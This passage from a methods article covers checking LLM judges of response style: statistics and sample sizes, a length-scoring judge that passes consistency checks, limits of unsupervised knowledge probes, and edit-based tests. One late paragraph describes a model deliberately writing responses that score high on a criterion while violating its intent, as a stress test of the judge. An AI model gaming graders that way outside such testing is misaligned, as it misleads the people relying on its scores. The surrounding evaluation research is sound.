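Scoring 200 responses on ten principles, at both poles and in two runs, takes 8,000 calls. Repeating only 50 of the responses in the second run reduces this to 5,000. At the price per call that Wang and colleagues reported for their training data, 8,000 calls would cost less than $3, although a judge that reasons at length would cost more. The number of calls grows quickly in larger designs. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 182.7 million calls to have 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses on 87 attributes,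 in both orders.

The number of responses determines how precise the statistics are. The usual interval for a correlation starts by converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n responses. For r = −0.8 and 100 responses, z is −1.099 and its standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.86 to −0.72.

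| Responses | 95% interval for r = −0.8 | Margin on the balance error, if the misses have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.91 to −0.59 | ±0.39 |
| 50 | −0.88 to −0.67 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | −0.86 to −0.72 | ±0.20 |
| 200 | −0.84 to −0.74 | ±0.14 |
| 400 | −0.83 to −0.76 | ±0.10 |

Estimates of weak correlations are less precise. With 100 responses, an r of −0.3 has a confidence interval from −0.47 to −0.11. Scoring the same 100 responses twice reduces noise in the scores, but the sample size is still 100.

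These formulas also assume that all responses are independent, but five responses to the same prompt aren't. A bootstrap over prompts allows for this. The developer draws 40 prompts at random from the original 40 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then keeps all the responses to each and recomputes the statistic. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

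Zhu resampled whole questions and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the judge's error rate. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given an interval about half as wide, roughly 3.7% to 5.7%.

When two judges score the same responses, the developer should compute the difference between the judges in every draw, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one judge is reliably better.

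### Deciding what counts as a pass

Neither check has a general pass mark. Spohn and colleagues didn't set one and instead chose the best judge among their candidates. A general mark would be hard to justify because the pole correlation depends on how much the responses differ, and the balance error depends on the scale.

A judge's balance error is more informative when compared with other values from the same responses. It should be well below the error from pairing the judge's follow and avoid scores at random, and not far above the error its noise alone would produce. Human ratings show how closely scores on the two questions can balance in practice. It is best for a developer to set any limits before seeing the results.

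The pattern of failures suggests what to change:

- If one judge fails on most principles and another passes with the same prompts, change the judge.
- If every judge fails on the same principle, have people answer both questions. If their scores don't fit together either, reword the pair.
- If people's scores still don't fit after rewording, or responses written to differ on the principle barely do, drop the principle.

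A reworded pair needs to be checked on a fresh set of responses, because someone who tries ten wordings on the same 200 responses and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) also reword some criteria and drop others. They reword criteria that responses can exploit, for example by replacing abstract terms with observable ones or splitting one criterion into several. They drop criteria that don't predict which response people prefer. Their example of a weak criterion is length, which separates many pairs even though people may prefer the longer response only about half the time. Their rule for dropping criteria would be wrong for a principle of style, because a developer expects some people to prefer each pole.

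### A judge that scores length

Suppose a judge scores length when asked how elaborate a response is, and reverses that score when asked how well the response avoids being elaborate. Each pair in the table gives the follow score, then the avoid score.

| Response | Correct scores | Scores from the length judge |
|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 9, 2 | 9, 2 |
| Long and repetitive | 3, 8 | 9, 2 |
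| Short and full of detail | 7, 4 | 3, 8 |
| Short and bare | 2, 9 | 2, 9 |

The length judge has a balance error of 0 and a pole correlation of −1, like an accurate judge. But its follow scores correlate at only 0.33 with the correct ones.

If the test contained only responses like those in the first and last rows, the two judges would give identical scores. A set of ordinary chatbot responses may come close to this. In the data that Spohn and colleagues published, "elaborate" and "verbose" have loadings of 0.84 and 0.79 on the same component, so their scores tend to rise together. We can't tell from the scores alone whether longer answers really are more detailed or the judge that produced those scores confuses the two.

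A judge that scored responses by any other property that varies, such as the number of commas, would pass both checks just as one that scored by length would, provided it reversed its score for the avoid question. Even a judge that scores every response backwards on the principle itself passes both checks.

### The same problem in probes for knowledge

An earlier attempt to use consistency in place of an answer key ran into this difficulty. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to recover true answers from a model's internal activations even when its written answers are false. They took yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", attached "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and recorded the activations for each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to turn the activations into a probability p+ that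 the "Yes" version is true and a probability p− that the "No" version is true.

The training used no correct answers. It minimized the sum of two penalties:

Consistency = [p+ − (1 − p−)]²

Confidence = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency penalty resembles the balance check, since it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would not penalize a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, much as the balance check passes a judge that always picks the middle of the scale. The confidence penalty does penalize such a probe, because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. Anticorrelation has a similar purpose but is less strict, because a judge that gives only the pairs 5 and 6 or 6 and 5 can have a pole correlation of −1.

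Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer. But the penalties couldn't determine which of the probe's two outputs meant "true", just as the balance and anticorrelation checks can't distinguish a backwards judge from a correct one. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy of the better assignment.

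Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would minimize both penalties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can reduce both to 0. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p+ = h and p− = 1 − h. The consistency penalty is then (h − h)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence penalty is 0 too.

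A second theorem extends this to probes that aren't certain. Starting from any probe, we can choose any set of answers and replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the probe disagrees with those answers. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same total penalty, provided the confidence penalty is symmetric between the two ends of the scale.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

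Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent feature in the activations may not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This search did no better than chance when the "better" poem was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the task indicated that preference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests newer methods on data in which other features are more prominent than truth.

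An LLM judge has one advantage over these probes: its prompt names the property. A judge asked about "elaborate" is much more likely to score length than the number of commas. If it scores the wrong property, that property will therefore probably be one that usually accompanies the principle, and this kind of mistake is the hardest to notice in ordinary responses.

### Stability and sensitivity

The two checks change the question and keep the response the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, do the reverse, to test whether a judge measures the property it is supposed to measure (its construct validity). They edit the response and record two rates:

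- **Invariance (S)** is the share of irrelevant edits, such as reordering clauses, that leave the verdict unchanged.
- **Sensitivity (R)** is the share of edits to the property itself that change the verdict.

Researchers asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it by removing words such as "may". The researchers set a cut-off on each judge's grades so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits left its verdict unchanged. With these cut-offs, average invariance was 94.5%, but average sensitivity was only 31.9%. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%. The judges detected 44.5% of changes such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of removed hedges.

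Most of the seven judges are small, inexpensive models, and a strict cut-off lowers sensitivity. Overclaiming in a single sentence may also be harder to detect than a persuasive tone. The results show that a stable judge can miss most of the changes it should detect, but they don't predict how well a judge will score style.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace the two rates. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The two rates average 0.5 for each judge, although neither judge tracks the property. If invariance (S) counts for 70%, the judge that never changes its verdict scores 0.7.

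The argument is convincing against averages, but it doesn't rule out every single-number score. The lower of the two rates, for example, is 0 for both useless judges and 1 for a perfect judge. But it doesn't show why a judge failed, because it gives 0.5 both to a judge that misses half of the relevant changes and to one that reacts to half of the irrelevant ones. Merging the balance error and the pole correlation into one score would hide the cause in the same way.

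### Reference labels or varied phrasings

Zhu argues that any claim about a judge itself, rather than the judge and its test material together, requires either reference labels or different phrasings of the same instruction. Reference labels give the correct answers, and different phrasings show how much the scores depend on the wording.

The two checks supply no reference labels and only a little evidence of how wording affects the judge's scores. The reversed avoid score is in effect an answer to a reworded follow question, so the balance error includes the effect of the rewording. But the checks use only two wordings, and any difference in meaning between them also adds to the error.

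Even three paraphrases give only a rough estimate of the variance due to phrasing. Zhu simulated 200 studies in which a judge scored 210 responses under three paraphrases and was perfectly consistent within each. The estimated variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily produce an estimate near zero or twice the true value.

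Roy and colleagues measure stability under paraphrase separately from consistency across reruns and agreement between judges, because each reflects a different source of variation. Scoring 200 responses on ten principles and their opposites, with three paraphrases of each question and one run per paraphrase, would take 12,000 calls.

### Comparing the judge with people

Human ratings can show that a judge is scoring the wrong property, provided people rate responses on which that property and the intended one differ. For "elaborate", the sample should include long, repetitive responses and short, detailed ones. Spohn and colleagues found it too expensive to collect real users' judgments for all their experiments, but checking a judge takes far fewer. Three people rating 50 responses on ten principles and their opposites would give 3,000 ratings.

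People also seem to agree more about single properties than about overall quality. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare responses in 23 cases. Pairs of raters agreed 92.3% of the time on individual attributes but 62.1% on which response was better overall. The researchers picked the cases by hand, mostly because judges had disagreed about them, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

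If the writing instruction replaces ratings as the label, any response written to be elaborate counts as elaborate. A model told to be elaborate will probably write more, so a judge that scores length would look excellent against such labels. Chen and colleagues found that in one dataset whose labels came from the way the responses were produced, a predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, got 99.6% of pairs right.

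Human ratings can have a milder form of the same problem. A predictor based on surface features also reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A developer should check how well length alone predicts the human ratings. If a judge predicts those ratings no better than length does, its agreement with people is little evidence that it can recognize elaboration.

### Changing only the principle

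A more direct test is to rewrite a response so that only how well it follows the principle changes. "You should cook the soup for quite a long time before you eat" and "Simmer the soup for forty minutes, until the lentils split and thicken it" both have 13 words, but the second is more detailed. A judge of elaboration should give the second a higher follow score and a lower avoid score. Padding the first sentence with repetition should change neither score.

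The table shows how four judges would respond, without noise. The direction-blind judge uses every mark equally often.

| Judge | Balance error | Pole correlation | Follow score after padding | Follow score after adding detail at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | −1 | Same | Higher |
| Scores length | 0 | −1 | Higher | Same |
| Scores elaboration backwards | 0 | −1 | Same | Lower |
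| Direction-blind | 5 | +1 | Same | Higher |

The edits expose the length judge and the backwards judge, which pass both checks. They expose the direction-blind judge only if the developer also asks the avoid question.

Real scores also change by chance. Yagubyan measured noise of 0.60 points, which gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a 2-point change on a single response is unlikely to be noise. Smaller effects can be detected only by averaging over many edits. The direction of each change matters too, because sensitivity as Chen and colleagues define it would also count a change in the wrong direction.

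Writing clean edits is the hard part. Chen and colleagues used one model to write them and a model from a different family to check that the facts and length had stayed about the same. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether the claim had become stronger or broader. They confirmed the change in 246 of the 288 edits meant to alter the claim's strength or breadth.

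The padding edits caused more trouble because the model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which strengthen a claim, and three rewrites of its instructions didn't stop it. With an automatic filter for such phrases, the share of padded sentences that most raters thought changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9%. But the raters still disagreed too much about padding for the researchers to use those edits.

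They also dropped edits that added detail without widening the claim. Agreement on these was only 40.4%, so anyone testing "elaborate" should expect similar disputes and have people check the edits before the judge scores them.

Another test can find mistakes that nobody thought to write an edit for. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses designed to score high on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model, which couldn't see the scores, checked whether each high-scoring response did violate the intent. The attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time, and 36.0% after the researchers rewrote the criteria. For "elaborate", the model would try to get a high follow score and a low avoid score without adding any detail. If padding works every time, the judge is probably scoring length.
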